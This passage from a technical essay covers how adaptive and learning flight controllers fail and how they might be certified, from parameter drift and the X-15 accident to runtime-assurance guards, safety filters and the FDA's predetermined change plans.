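| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Instability |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Output seems to settle, gain drifts, instability |
| 0 | 3.0 | The same |

At 16.1 radians per second, the closed loop lags by half a cycle, so the learner's corrections reinforce the error. A designer can keep such frequencies out of the commands. The last two rows are more serious because nobody controls the disturbances. The instability in those rows comes from the same slow drift as in the previous example. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains at the output, as in the formula above. They also rejected the obvious remedy of filtering the output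 or the error, and concluded that the existing algorithms were not "serious practical alternatives" to other methods of control.

### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Three changes to the learning rule prevent $k$ from drifting away. The table shows each one applied to the one-parameter example, where a gain above 15.1 makes the system unstable.

| Rule | Final gain for $d = 1$ | Final gain for $d = 3$ |
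|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes 15.1 after 15.5 minutes | Passes 15.1 in under two minutes |
| Dead zone: no learning while $x$ is within ±0.2 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| Leakage: $dk/dt = x^2 - 0.01k$ | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| Projection: $k$ may not exceed 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A dead zone guarantees that learning stops as long as the disturbance stays within the limit the designer assumed. The controller then tolerates any motion smaller than the zone. In the table, when $d$ is 3, a zone sized for $d = 1$ lets the gain reach 16, which is too high.

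With leakage, $x$ and $k$ stay bounded for any bounded disturbance, and the designer doesn't need to know the disturbance's limit in advance. But the bound on $k$ may still be higher than the delay allows. Leakage also reduces $k$ when there is no disturbance, until $k$ is only just large enough and the motion settles at 0.1 instead of zero.

Projection keeps $k$ inside a range that the designer chooses, regardless of the data, and the Lyapunov proof still holds if some value in the range is larger than $a$. It gives no guarantee if damage raises $a$ to 12. Keeping the gain below 15.1 is also not enough to guarantee stability, because that limit applies to a constant gain, and a rapidly changing gain needs its own proof. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a smooth form of projection makes the loop robust to unmodelled dynamics.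 Their result covers linear plants that have constant coefficients and whose states are all measurable.

Nguyen, of NASA, uses a different damping term, called the optimal control modification. As learning becomes very fast, a linear plant with this term behaves like an ordinary linear system, so engineers can analyse it with standard tools. NASA later flew this version.

### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

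L1 adaptive control places a low-pass filter between the learner and the control surfaces and lets the learner run very fast. It is named after the L1 norm, which its proofs use to choose the filter. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) promise "guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation" in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*. According to the University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the delay the system can tolerate stays above a fixed limit however fast it learns, and designers can predict performance bounds for the whole operation, including the first moments after a change.

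The one-parameter example shows where such a guarantee can come from. Suppose the designer wants the motion to decay at a rate $m$. The learner estimates the whole unwanted effect $ax + d$, and the controller cancels it through a filter of bandwidth $\omega$. If the learner were infinitely fast, the algebra would reduce to

$$u = -(m+\omega)\,x - m\omega\int x\,dt.$$

This is a proportional-integral controller with constant gains, so engineers can calculate before the flight how much delay it can tolerate. With $a = 1$, $m = 1$ and $\omega = 5$, the loop tolerates a delay of 0.21 seconds. Raising $\omega$ to 20 makes it cancel disturbances faster but reduces the tolerable delay to 0.07 seconds.

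Critics say that the filter adds nothing. *L1-Adaptive Control* analyses a simple plant with measurable states and finds that the filter worsens the bounds on both performance and robustness. It adds that very fast learning makes the equations numerically fragile and the scheme less robust to unmodelled dynamics. *What is L1 adaptive control* calls some published comparisons with older schemes misleading and points out that filters in adaptive control are not new. The calculation above partly supports each side. The speed of learning no longer has to limit robustness, at least in the ideal case, but designers must still trade performance against robustness when they choose the filter. Less of the design is adaptive as it approaches that ideal.

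L1 controllers have flown. Gregory and Valavani tested one against the Rohrs counterexample in simulations and on a small unmanned aircraft, and report that it remained stable and predictable. Valavani was one of the four researchers behind the 1983 counterexample. According to *X-15 in flight*, a photograph caption from Edwards Air Force Base, the US Air Force Test Pilot School has tested a University of Illinois controller meant to work on any fly-by-wire aircraft.

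### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when his X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up while descending from about 80 kilometres. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call the accident the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Only one of the three X-15 aircraft carried the MH-96 adaptive controller. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the MH-96 raised its gains until its output began to oscillate at the frequencies where engineers expected instability, then lowered them. This kept the gains as high as stability seemed to allow, without a table of settings for different speeds and altitudes. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as or better than the other two, especially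 during re-entry. The method came before the Lyapunov-based designs of the 1970s and had no comparable proof of stability. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* reports that during development, engineers encountered structural resonance and control surfaces that could not move as fast as the controller commanded.

Barshi, Statler and Orr set out the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experiment, because it was not considered flight-critical. Malfunction lights came on, and ground control acknowledged them but continued the mission. The aircraft drifted in yaw while Adams was using an instrument with two display modes, which he probably misread.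 It entered a spin, came out after three turns, and went into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but that the electrical fault started the accident. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he changed to the left-hand control stick, but apparently forgot. Ground control could probably have saved the flight by ending the mission early. Rushby lists the accident as a death "due to adaptive control", which blames the controller more than this evidence supports.

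Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident with a modern controller, based on stability proofs, in place of the MH-96. The simulated aircraft completed its flight, and they conclude that today's methods would have brought all of the programme's roughly 200 flights home safely. That conclusion is too strong, because the proof covers the failure they simulated, which may not be the one that happened. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, which was their own assumption, and their model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

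NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, NASA's heavy rocket, that borrows concepts from the MH-96. Miller, Orr and colleagues (2015) report testing that controller on an aircraft before using it on the rocket.

### NASA's F-15 and F/A-18 experiments

In 2006 NASA began flying an F-15 whose neural network learned during flight. Bosworth describes the design in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. In pitch, the network simply multiplied seven signals by one weight each and added the results. It was therefore closer to a method for tuning a few parameters than to a flexible learner, and engineers could say what most of the weights did. The design used all three repairs: dead zones 20% larger than the errors seen in simulated manoeuvres without a failure, limits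 on each weight, and a leakage term in the learning rule.

Engineers imitated damage by reprogramming the small forward wings to destabilise the aircraft. The table shows two margins, with and without learning. The first is how far feedback strength could fall before the aircraft became unstable, and the second is how much extra lag the feedback loop could tolerate, in degrees of a cycle.

| Simulated failure | Tolerable fall, no learning | Tolerable fall, learning | Tolerable lag, no learning | Tolerable lag, learning |
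|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown | 12° | Not flown |

For a severe failure, both margins more than doubled with learning. This is probably the best flight evidence that adaptation can help a damaged aircraft, though the damage was simulated.

However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and one reached its limit. The aircraft matched the reference model more closely, but the feedback kept getting stronger and a resonance began to appear at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warns that further adaptation could have excited the aircraft's structure. As in the one-parameter example, the learning rule responded to the tracking error but did not measure the shrinking margin.

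NASA then tried simpler controllers on a modified F/A-18, which made ten research flights in 2011. NASA reports improvements similar to those on the F-15, but also several kinds of harmful interaction between pilot and controller. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, compares three versions. The simplest had in effect one learned parameter each for pitch and roll. The second added Nguyen's damping term and slowed learning during large motions. The third also estimated disturbances.

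With simulated losses of damping, all three versions made large corrections easier, but the benefit for precise tracking was small or uncertain. On the undamaged aircraft, the most complex version made handling noticeably worse. In one test, the second version tracked about as accurately as the undamaged aircraft with its ordinary controller, but the same pilot rated the second version 5 and the undamaged aircraft 2, on a scale where 1 is best.

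The worst event happened in formation flight, when the lead aircraft's wingtip vortex pushed the test aircraft steadily to one side and left a constant bias in the roll error. The roll parameter had already reached the value that cancelled the simulated failure. Within about two seconds, the bias drove the parameter through zero to the same value with the opposite sign, which doubled the effect of the failure. A severe oscillation between pilot and aircraft followed. Hanson and colleagues suggest filtering steady signals out of the learner's inputs, as the pitch controller already did. Rohrs and colleagues had described this weakness to steady disturbances almost thirty years earlier, and it was still present in a controller that included a later repair. The simplest version of the controller showed no significant side effects in flight, although in the simulator it had over-adapted until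 the loop went unstable.

### Guided bombs

Adaptive control is used in production weapons. IEEE Control Systems Society's *Robust Adaptive Control for the Joint Direct Attack Munition* (2019), by two Boeing engineers, describes its use on a kit that turns unguided bombs into guided ones. A fixed controller, designed to tolerate a range of errors in the aerodynamic model, controls the bomb in normal flight. On the laser-guided version, the adaptive part engages only if the bomb starts to deviate from its expected behaviour. This let Boeing add the laser sensor to the nose without expensive wind-tunnel tests.

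The bomb avoids most of the difficulties described above. Its flight is short, so parameters have little time to drift, and it has no pilot to interact with the controller. A control failure can still kill people on the ground, but no airworthiness authority has to approve the bomb for carrying passengers.

### Why stability margins do not carry over

Designers of fixed controllers commonly require the loop to stay stable if the feedback doubles or halves in strength, or if the loop lags by an extra 45 degrees. These margins allow for errors in the model. They work because a linear loop with constant gains has margins that do not change over time, and because its stability does not depend on the pilot's inputs or the wind.

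Neither holds for a controller that learns. In the one-parameter example, an engineer would measure a comfortable gain margin of 2.3 after one minute, but nine minutes later it would be 1.15. The second value depends on the disturbance in between, so no single measurement can certify the loop. On the F-15, Bosworth calculated the margins by holding the weights at their average during the manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Those margins describe a fixed controller that resembles the adaptive one for a short time.

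Wilkinson and colleagues note that adaptation can improve robustness when the aircraft changes unexpectedly. But it may not help when engineers already understand the dynamics well, and it can be less robust than a fixed design if learning is slow. They do not count gain scheduling as adaptive because engineers fix the settings in advance. They found no adaptive systems in civil aviation, so no passenger aircraft was flying with a certified adaptive controller when their report appeared in April 2016.

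### Rushby's analysis of certification

Rushby thinks better control theory could overcome two of the obstacles to certification. One is that the learner and the ordinary controller share the same task and may interfere with each other. The other is that engineers cannot verify stability against a model that the system learns only in flight. The Lyapunov proofs show he is right in principle, since they hold for every value of $a$.

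His objection to using adaptive control for damaged aircraft is harder to answer. Any certification rests on assumptions about the damage, and he considers it almost impossible to state useful ones, since a surface may come off cleanly or stay attached and flap. In the F/A-18 tests, the engineers simulated the loss of damping by changing almost exactly the coefficients that the controller's parameters could correct. This was reasonable for an experiment, but real damage may not take that form.

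A designer could keep the ordinary controller for the intact aircraft and switch to the adaptive one after damage. Rushby believes that nobody could certify an automatic switch and that pilots would never use a manual one. He therefore sketches a two-part proof for adaptation that runs all the time. The first part would show that the ordinary controller keeps the aircraft stable if the adaptation stays small, and the second that the adaptation stays small if the aircraft is stable. Ashish Tiwari has used software and Lyapunov functions to verify properties of one such design.

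In the one-parameter example, the gain is rising by only 0.005 per second when the loop becomes unstable, so a limit on the speed of adaptation would not have prevented the instability. To keep adaptation small, the limit has to apply to the total change. Rushby suggests enforcing it with a monitor, which the crew could remove as a last resort.

He is also unconvinced that the accidents usually cited in favour of adaptive control justify it. In 1989 a DC-10 lost all its hydraulics and crashed at Sioux City, and in 1994 a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh after its rudder moved to its limit. In both cases he would prefer a better aeroplane to adaptive control. He finds adaptation more attractive for routine work such as improving trim and replacing some gain schedules, with a simple certified controller ready to take over.

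## The case for placing a verified guard around the learner

The third answer centers on Rushby's simple certified controller, which stands ready to take over from the adaptive one. If a guard small enough to verify by ordinary methods can always keep the aircraft safe, the safety argument can leave out the learner's weights and stays valid however they change. Engineers call this runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that verifying the guard does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when that controller changes.

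### The Simplex architecture

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast one run, but allow it only to rearrange the items, never to add or delete any. They then check the order in a single pass. If the items are out of order, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts them, so the final result is always correct, whatever mistakes the fast program contains.

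A flight controller is harder to guard, because often nobody can check whether a command is correct before it takes effect. The Simplex architecture therefore checks only whether a backup controller could still recover the aircraft after the command. It needs a monitor to run this check, the backup controller, and a switch between the backup and the unverified controller. In Sha's main example, the Boeing 777, the normal controller was new and complex, while the secondary controller used control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft is meant to stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

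Engineers have to verify that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the guard, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have considered. Timing needs particular care if the learner shares a computer with the guard, since a network that adds neurons could use up the processor time the backup needs.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

A guard has to act before the system breaks a limit, while the backup controller can still prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that violate no limit from the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the first set but not the second, because it has not hit the wall yet but no controller can stop it in time.

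A car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that deliver at least 5 m/s², needs up to $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. If 0.6 seconds can pass between the monitor's last check and the moment the brakes bite, and the learner may be accelerating at 3 m/s² throughout, the car can cover 12.5 metres and reach 21.8 metres per second, from which it needs up to 47.5 metres to stop. The guard therefore has to switch to braking while the car is still just over 60 metres from the wall.

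Most aircraft have no such formula, so the guard simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and checks that it ends somewhere safe. A car or hovering aircraft can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in flight, can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the simulation may become less accurate the further ahead it runs.

### The ASTM standard for aircraft

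ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets requirements for this pattern. It covers any function that has not gone through the usual aviation development process, including machine learning and commercial software whose source code is unavailable. Besides the monitor, switch and backup, the standard requires an input manager, which checks incoming data before the guard uses it.

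The designer sets outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross and, inside them, a threshold that triggers the backup. The gap between the two has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, as in the 60-metre calculation. The arrangement has failed if the backup lets the aircraft cross the outer bounds.

The guard covers only those conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble and some backup can deal with it:

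$$D = \Bigl(\bigcup_i D_{\text{backup},i}\Bigr) \cap \Bigl(\bigcup_j D_{\text{monitor},j}\Bigr).$$

If the monitors work at every speed but there is no evidence that any backup works below 60 knots, the designer has to prevent use of the system below that speed.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the standard's 2021 edition. The group includes an FAA software specialist and the Boeing engineer who chaired the working group. The guard must have the same assurance level as the function it bounds, so a level A function needs a level A guard. Runtime assurance therefore applies the same rigour to something simpler. One of the standard's worked examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a verified recovery function as its first backup and the pilot as its second. Another is a neural adaptive controller on an experimental aircraft,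 where a safety pilot takes over if the controller behaves incorrectly.

The ASTM standard was written with unmanned aircraft in mind, though its scope allows some use on crewed ones. Following it does not amount to certification. EASA's 2024 concept paper, which leaves out online learning, is stricter. ASTM tells designers not to use a guard to make up for a badly designed function. Hobbs and colleagues likewise expect some confidence in the main controller, so even advocates of runtime assurance do not claim that the learner can be arbitrarily bad.

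The best in-service evidence comes from a guard around a human pilot, another component that nobody can verify. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which continually projects a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

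### Safety filters

A Simplex switch gives the learner full control up to the threshold and none beyond it. A safety filter changes the learner's command only as far as safety requires. One way to build such a filter uses a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is zero or positive in every safe state. The filter permits only commands for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and picks the permitted command closest to the learner's. When $h$ is large, it may fall quickly. At $h = 0$ it may not fall at all, so the system stays in the safe set.

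For the car, let $h$ be the distance $d$ to the wall minus the braking distance, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the guaranteed braking of 5 m/s². With acceleration $u$, the condition becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table gives the limit at 20 metres per second with $\alpha = 0.5$, ignoring delays.

| Distance to wall | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
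|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A Simplex guard would not intervene until the distance fell to 40 metres, and would then brake at full strength. The barrier starts braking earlier and more gently, which is easier on passengers and brakes. But finding a suitable $h$, like finding a Lyapunov function, is usually difficult for complicated systems.

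A predictive filter avoids much of that work by planning ahead. At every step, the filter in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) looks for a sequence of commands that respects all limits and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. It chooses a plan whose first command is as close as possible to the learner's. If it finds no plan at the next step, the system stays safe by following the rest of the previous plan and, once in the small set, switching to a controller that can keep it safe indefinitely. The safety proof assumes a linear model, disturbances within a known limit, and exact knowledge of the present state.

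### A filter that learns its own model

The 2018 filter treats everything it does not know about the aircraft as disturbance, which makes it cautious. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, separate the unknown constants $\theta$, such as the stiffness of a spring, from the disturbance $w$, which changes at every step:

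$$x_{k+1} = A(\theta)\,x_k + B(\theta)\,u_k + w_k.$$

The designer supplies a set $\mathbb{W}$ that contains every possible disturbance and a set $\Theta_0$ that contains the true $\theta$. At each step, the filter then does the following:

1. It measures the new state and works out which parameter values could explain it with some disturbance in $\mathbb{W}$:

$$\Delta_k = \{\theta : B(\theta)u_{k-1} + w + A(\theta)x_{k-1} = x_k \ \text{for some}\ w \in \mathbb{W}\}.$$

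2. It discards all the others, so that $\Theta_k = \Theta_{k-1} \cap \Delta_k$.
3. It looks for a plan that respects the limits and ends in the safe final set for every $\theta$ in $\Theta_k$ and every disturbance in $\mathbb{W}$, with a first command as close as possible to the learner's.
4. If it finds one, it applies the first command. If not, it continues with the last successful plan, and after that with the controller for the final set.

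The set of possible parameters never grows, because step 2 only removes values. The true value always stays in the set, since the actual disturbance is in $\mathbb{W}$. Uninformative data remove nothing, so this method has no equivalent of covariance wind-up.

The region in which the filter can guarantee safety grows for the same reason. A plan that works for every parameter in a set also works for every parameter in a subset, so no safe state is lost as the set shrinks. If measurements show that the car's brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² instead of 5, its braking distance falls from 40 metres to 33, and some states between those distances become safe. The filter can also enlarge its final set by adding any state from which it has already found a plan, because later plans can safely end there. If the planning problem is convex, it can also add any state between two such states.

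Didier and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on chains of masses joined by springs of unknown stiffness. The next table shows the share of permitted states from which each filter could guarantee safety.

| Filter | 3 masses | 8 masses |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 filter, without learning | 38% | Too complex to compute |
| Adaptive filter at the start | 62% | 24% |
| After 30 seconds of learning | 75% | 48% |
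| With the enlarged final set as well | 79% | 53% |

The calculation took 6 milliseconds on average with three masses and 340 with eight. The controller needs a new command every 200 milliseconds, so the eight-mass version would need a faster computer or a simpler calculation to run in real time.

### A worked example with one unknown number

Suppose that

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + u + \theta + w,$$

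that $x$ must not exceed 10, that $\theta$ is a constant between −1 and 1, and that $w$ is never larger than 0.1 in either direction. Suppose also that $u$ can go down to −1.1, so that the guard can always hold $x$ at 10 even in the worst case.

At $x = 8$ the guard has to allow for $\theta = 1$ and $w = 0.1$, so it permits $u$ up to $10 - 8 - 1 - 0.1 = 0.9$.

Now the guard subtracts $x$ and $u$ from one measured next state and gets $\theta + w = 0.3$. Since $w$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, $\theta$ must lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The next time $x$ is 8, the limit on $u$ is $10 - 8 - 0.4 - 0.1 = 1.5$. If the learner outputs a command of 1.2, the guard passes it unchanged, whereas before the observation it would have cut the command to 0.9.

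The calculation is only as good as the assumed limit on $w$. Suppose that $w$ can really reach 0.5, that $\theta$ is 0.7, and that the observed 0.3 came from $w = -0.4$. The guard has then ruled out the true value. It allows $u = 1.5$, and if the next disturbance is 0.4, the state becomes

$$8 + 1.5 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 10.6.$$

Without learning, the guard would have allowed only 0.9, and the state would have stopped at exactly 10. The margin for uncertainty about $\theta$ happened to cover the mistake about $w$, and learning removed that margin.

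After the violation, the guard observes $\theta + w = 1.1$, which would put $\theta$ between 1.0 and 1.2. This range does not overlap with 0.2 to 0.4, so no possible value of $\theta$ is left and the assumption must be wrong. The guard detects this error one step too late, and an earlier warning is possible only if two observations happen to differ by more than 0.2.

With the correct limit of 0.5, the guard would have started at $u \le 0.5$, and the same observation would have raised the bound only to 0.7. The designer therefore has a strong incentive to assume small disturbances.

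### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The guarantee of Didier and colleagues covers the worst case. It rules out any violation while its assumptions hold, but gives no protection once they fail. Some newer guards allow a small probability of error so that they can learn a much wider range of effects.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) combines a control barrier function with a small neural network that learns, in flight, how the real vehicle differs from its model. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses the network's recent errors to calculate how far off its next prediction may be. The barrier condition must then hold for every difference within that margin. The proof assumes that the unknown effects and the vehicle's path change no faster than known rates.

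In simulation, a robot had to follow a circle that lay inside a forbidden sphere, so the guard had to intervene constantly. Pan and colleagues set the margin to contain the true effect 60% of the time. The robot never entered the sphere in ten trials of each type. When the disturbance varied, an earlier adaptive barrier let the robot stay inside the sphere 42.5% of the time, even after careful tuning.

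A 38-gram quadrotor then flew between two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second from a row of fans, with the margin set at 90%. The results are averages over five flights of each version.

| Guard | Time in the forbidden zone | Average distance from it |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier without a learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Earlier adaptive barriers | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural barrier, learning in flight | 0.38% to 1.43% | 0.16 to 0.18 m |
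| Neural barrier, trained beforehand | 0.41% to 1.38% | 0.12 to 0.14 m |

Learning in flight let the quadrotor pass closer to the obstacles, but the quadrotor spent at least six times as long in the forbidden zone as it did with the barrier that did not learn. These violations are consistent with a guarantee that allows one margin in ten to be wrong.

The flights also used an approximate margin instead of the one from the paper's main theorem, which has the strongest proof. In simulation, the theorem's margin prevented every violation but made the guard much more cautious. With a varying disturbance, it kept the robot an average of 2.62 metres from the sphere, compared with 1.59 metres for the barrier without a learned model, so it lost the benefit of learning in that test.

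The stated probability also applies to one prediction at a time. The guard recalculates its margin ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. Even if only one margin in a million were wrong, the guard would average 0.036 errors per flight hour. An error does not necessarily cause a collision, because the barrier usually leaves some spare distance, but a comparison with aviation's $10^{-9}$ would first require evidence of how rarely these errors lead to collisions.

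Guards can combine the two kinds of evidence. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (2022) proposes one monitor that calculates which states the aircraft could reach and another that uses statistics, alongside verification in simulators before deployment. The framework is meant to allow continuous learning.

### Functions with no safe fallback

All of these guards need a safe state to which they can switch the system. An infusion pump can stop giving a painkiller, but a ventilator must keep the patient breathing. An aircraft can circle at altitude until its fuel runs low, but it cannot do this a few metres above the runway. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. These restrictions are sensible, but they leave the pilot without the system's protection in some of the most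 demanding phases of flight.

Aircraft damage is a more serious problem for advocates of adaptive control. The strongest reason to let a controller learn in flight is that a fixed one may not cope with a damaged aircraft. But the backup is normally a fixed controller that engineers verified on an intact aircraft. If it could not fly the damaged aircraft, the guard would have no working backup to switch to, and if it could, there would be less need for the learner.

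*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses part of this problem by adding a monitor that estimates how far the aircraft has departed from its model, and a backup controller that tolerates a class of physical failures. The guard can then handle a wider range of damage, but an engineer still has to describe that range in advance, which Rushby considers almost impossible to do usefully.

### Errors that deceive learner and guard alike

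In the worked example, suppose a sensor reports $x = 8$ when the true value is 9. The guard allows $u = 1.5$, and with $\theta = 0.4$ and $w = 0.1$ the state becomes 11. If the designer knows the sensor is never wrong by more than 1, the guard can subtract 1 from its limit. Engineers can justify such an error bound for an altimeter, but nobody has one for a neural network that uses a camera image to determine whether the runway is clear.

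A shared sensor can also remove much of the guard's benefit, because one fault can make the learner and the guard fail together. Suppose the learner issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses one in 10,000 of those commands. If the two failures are independent, the combination fails about once in $10^7$ hours. But if one dangerous command in a hundred comes from a sensor fault that also causes the guard to miss it, the combination fails about once in $10^5$ hours, which is a hundred times as often, and improving the guard's software would hardly change that rate.

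ASTM's input manager is meant to catch bad data. It can reject impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and can catch some plausible errors by comparing several sensors. Such checks can also reject good data, as happened on the Hitomi satellite. Auto GCAS switches itself off if a system it relies on has failed, because with wrong attitude data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also gets terrain heights from a stored map, so a pilot's misjudgement of the ground does not affect it. A guard around a vision network needs a similarly independent source of data, but many tasks use a camera because no other sensor could do the job.

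### Guards that intervene too often

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided not to count an intervention as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a pull-up could prevent a crash. Intervening so late leaves little room for error in the terrain map or the model of the aircraft.

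If a learner repeatedly reaches its limits, the guard takes over, brings the aircraft back and returns control, and then the learner makes the same mistake again. ASTM tells designers to prevent such rapid switching, for example by keeping the backup in control for longer. If the guard has to step in often, the backup does much of the flying and the system loses the benefit of the learner's better performance.

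The guard's interventions can also make the learner's estimates wrong. Suppose the true value of the roll parameter $b$, the roll acceleration per unit of aileron deflection, is 2. The learner commands a deflection of 1, the guard reduces it to 0.5, and the aircraft responds with an acceleration of 1. If the learner calculates $b$ from the deflection it commanded, it will get 1, half the true value, and then command deflections twice as large as they should be. The designer can prevent this by giving the learner the deflection that the guard applied.

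### When the guard itself learns

If the guard also learns, the component that was supposed to be simple has the same certification problem as the learner. The filter of Didier and colleagues could still plausibly be proved safe in advance, because the only thing that changes is a set of physical parameters, and that set can only shrink. An engineer can analyse the largest set before the first flight, and every later set lies inside it. By contrast, Pan and colleagues' guard contains a network that retrains about twice a second, and the guard's safety depends on a margin calculated from the last few seconds of data.

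Even the simpler filter assumes that $\theta$ stays constant. It never readmits a value it has ruled out, so if damage moves $\theta$ from 0.3 to 0.9 in the worked example, it still allows $u = 1.5$. The state can then reach $8 + 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 10.5$, even if every disturbance stays within its limit. If $\theta$ can only drift slowly, the designer can widen the set a little at every step. To cover a sudden jump to any value in the original range, the filter would have to assume that full range at every step, which brings the limit on $u$ at $x = 8$ back to 0.9.

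## The case for approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that freezes its model has to seek approval for each significant new version, and the wait can make the update useless. In the faster of the two earlier drift examples, no update schedule worked because retraining and approval took eight months. If they took two months, an update every four months would be enough.

The fourth answer shortens the wait by having the authority decide in advance. The authority approves a list of permitted changes and a procedure for checking each one, and the manufacturer may then release any version that passes. Nobody can test these later versions at the time of approval because they do not exist yet, so the evidence has to show that the procedure is unlikely to let an unsafe version through.

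### The FDA's change plans

The most developed scheme of this kind is in US medical-device regulation. Under a law of December 2022, a manufacturer can change a device without a new submission if the change follows a plan that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised together with the device. The agency calls this a predetermined change control plan. Its current advice for AI devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaced a version issued in December 2024. Both versions divide a plan into the same parts:

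- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Examples are retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use.
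- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It fixes the acceptance criteria before anyone has seen the new version.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol deals with the risks.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar, gives a hypothetical example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. Its plan allows retraining to make it faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) stay above set levels. Retraining speeds up processing by 20% without a measurable loss of accuracy, so the manufacturer can release the new version and record the change in its own files. Changing the dose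 of the imaging drug would require a new submission, because the plan does not mention the dose.

If a new version fails its acceptance criteria because of the change itself, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the version. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can have it seized.

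The plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The agency says it will consider such plans, suggests "boundaries or guardrails" for the range of automatic updates, and urges manufacturers to discuss their plans before applying. A plan can also allow local changes, so that the same product behaves differently in two hospitals or for two patients, but the manufacturer must describe which local conditions justify a difference. The FDA also mentions devices that change continuously as they receive new data, so the guidance as written is much more permissive than the aviation rules that exclude online learning.

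### What the authorised plans cover

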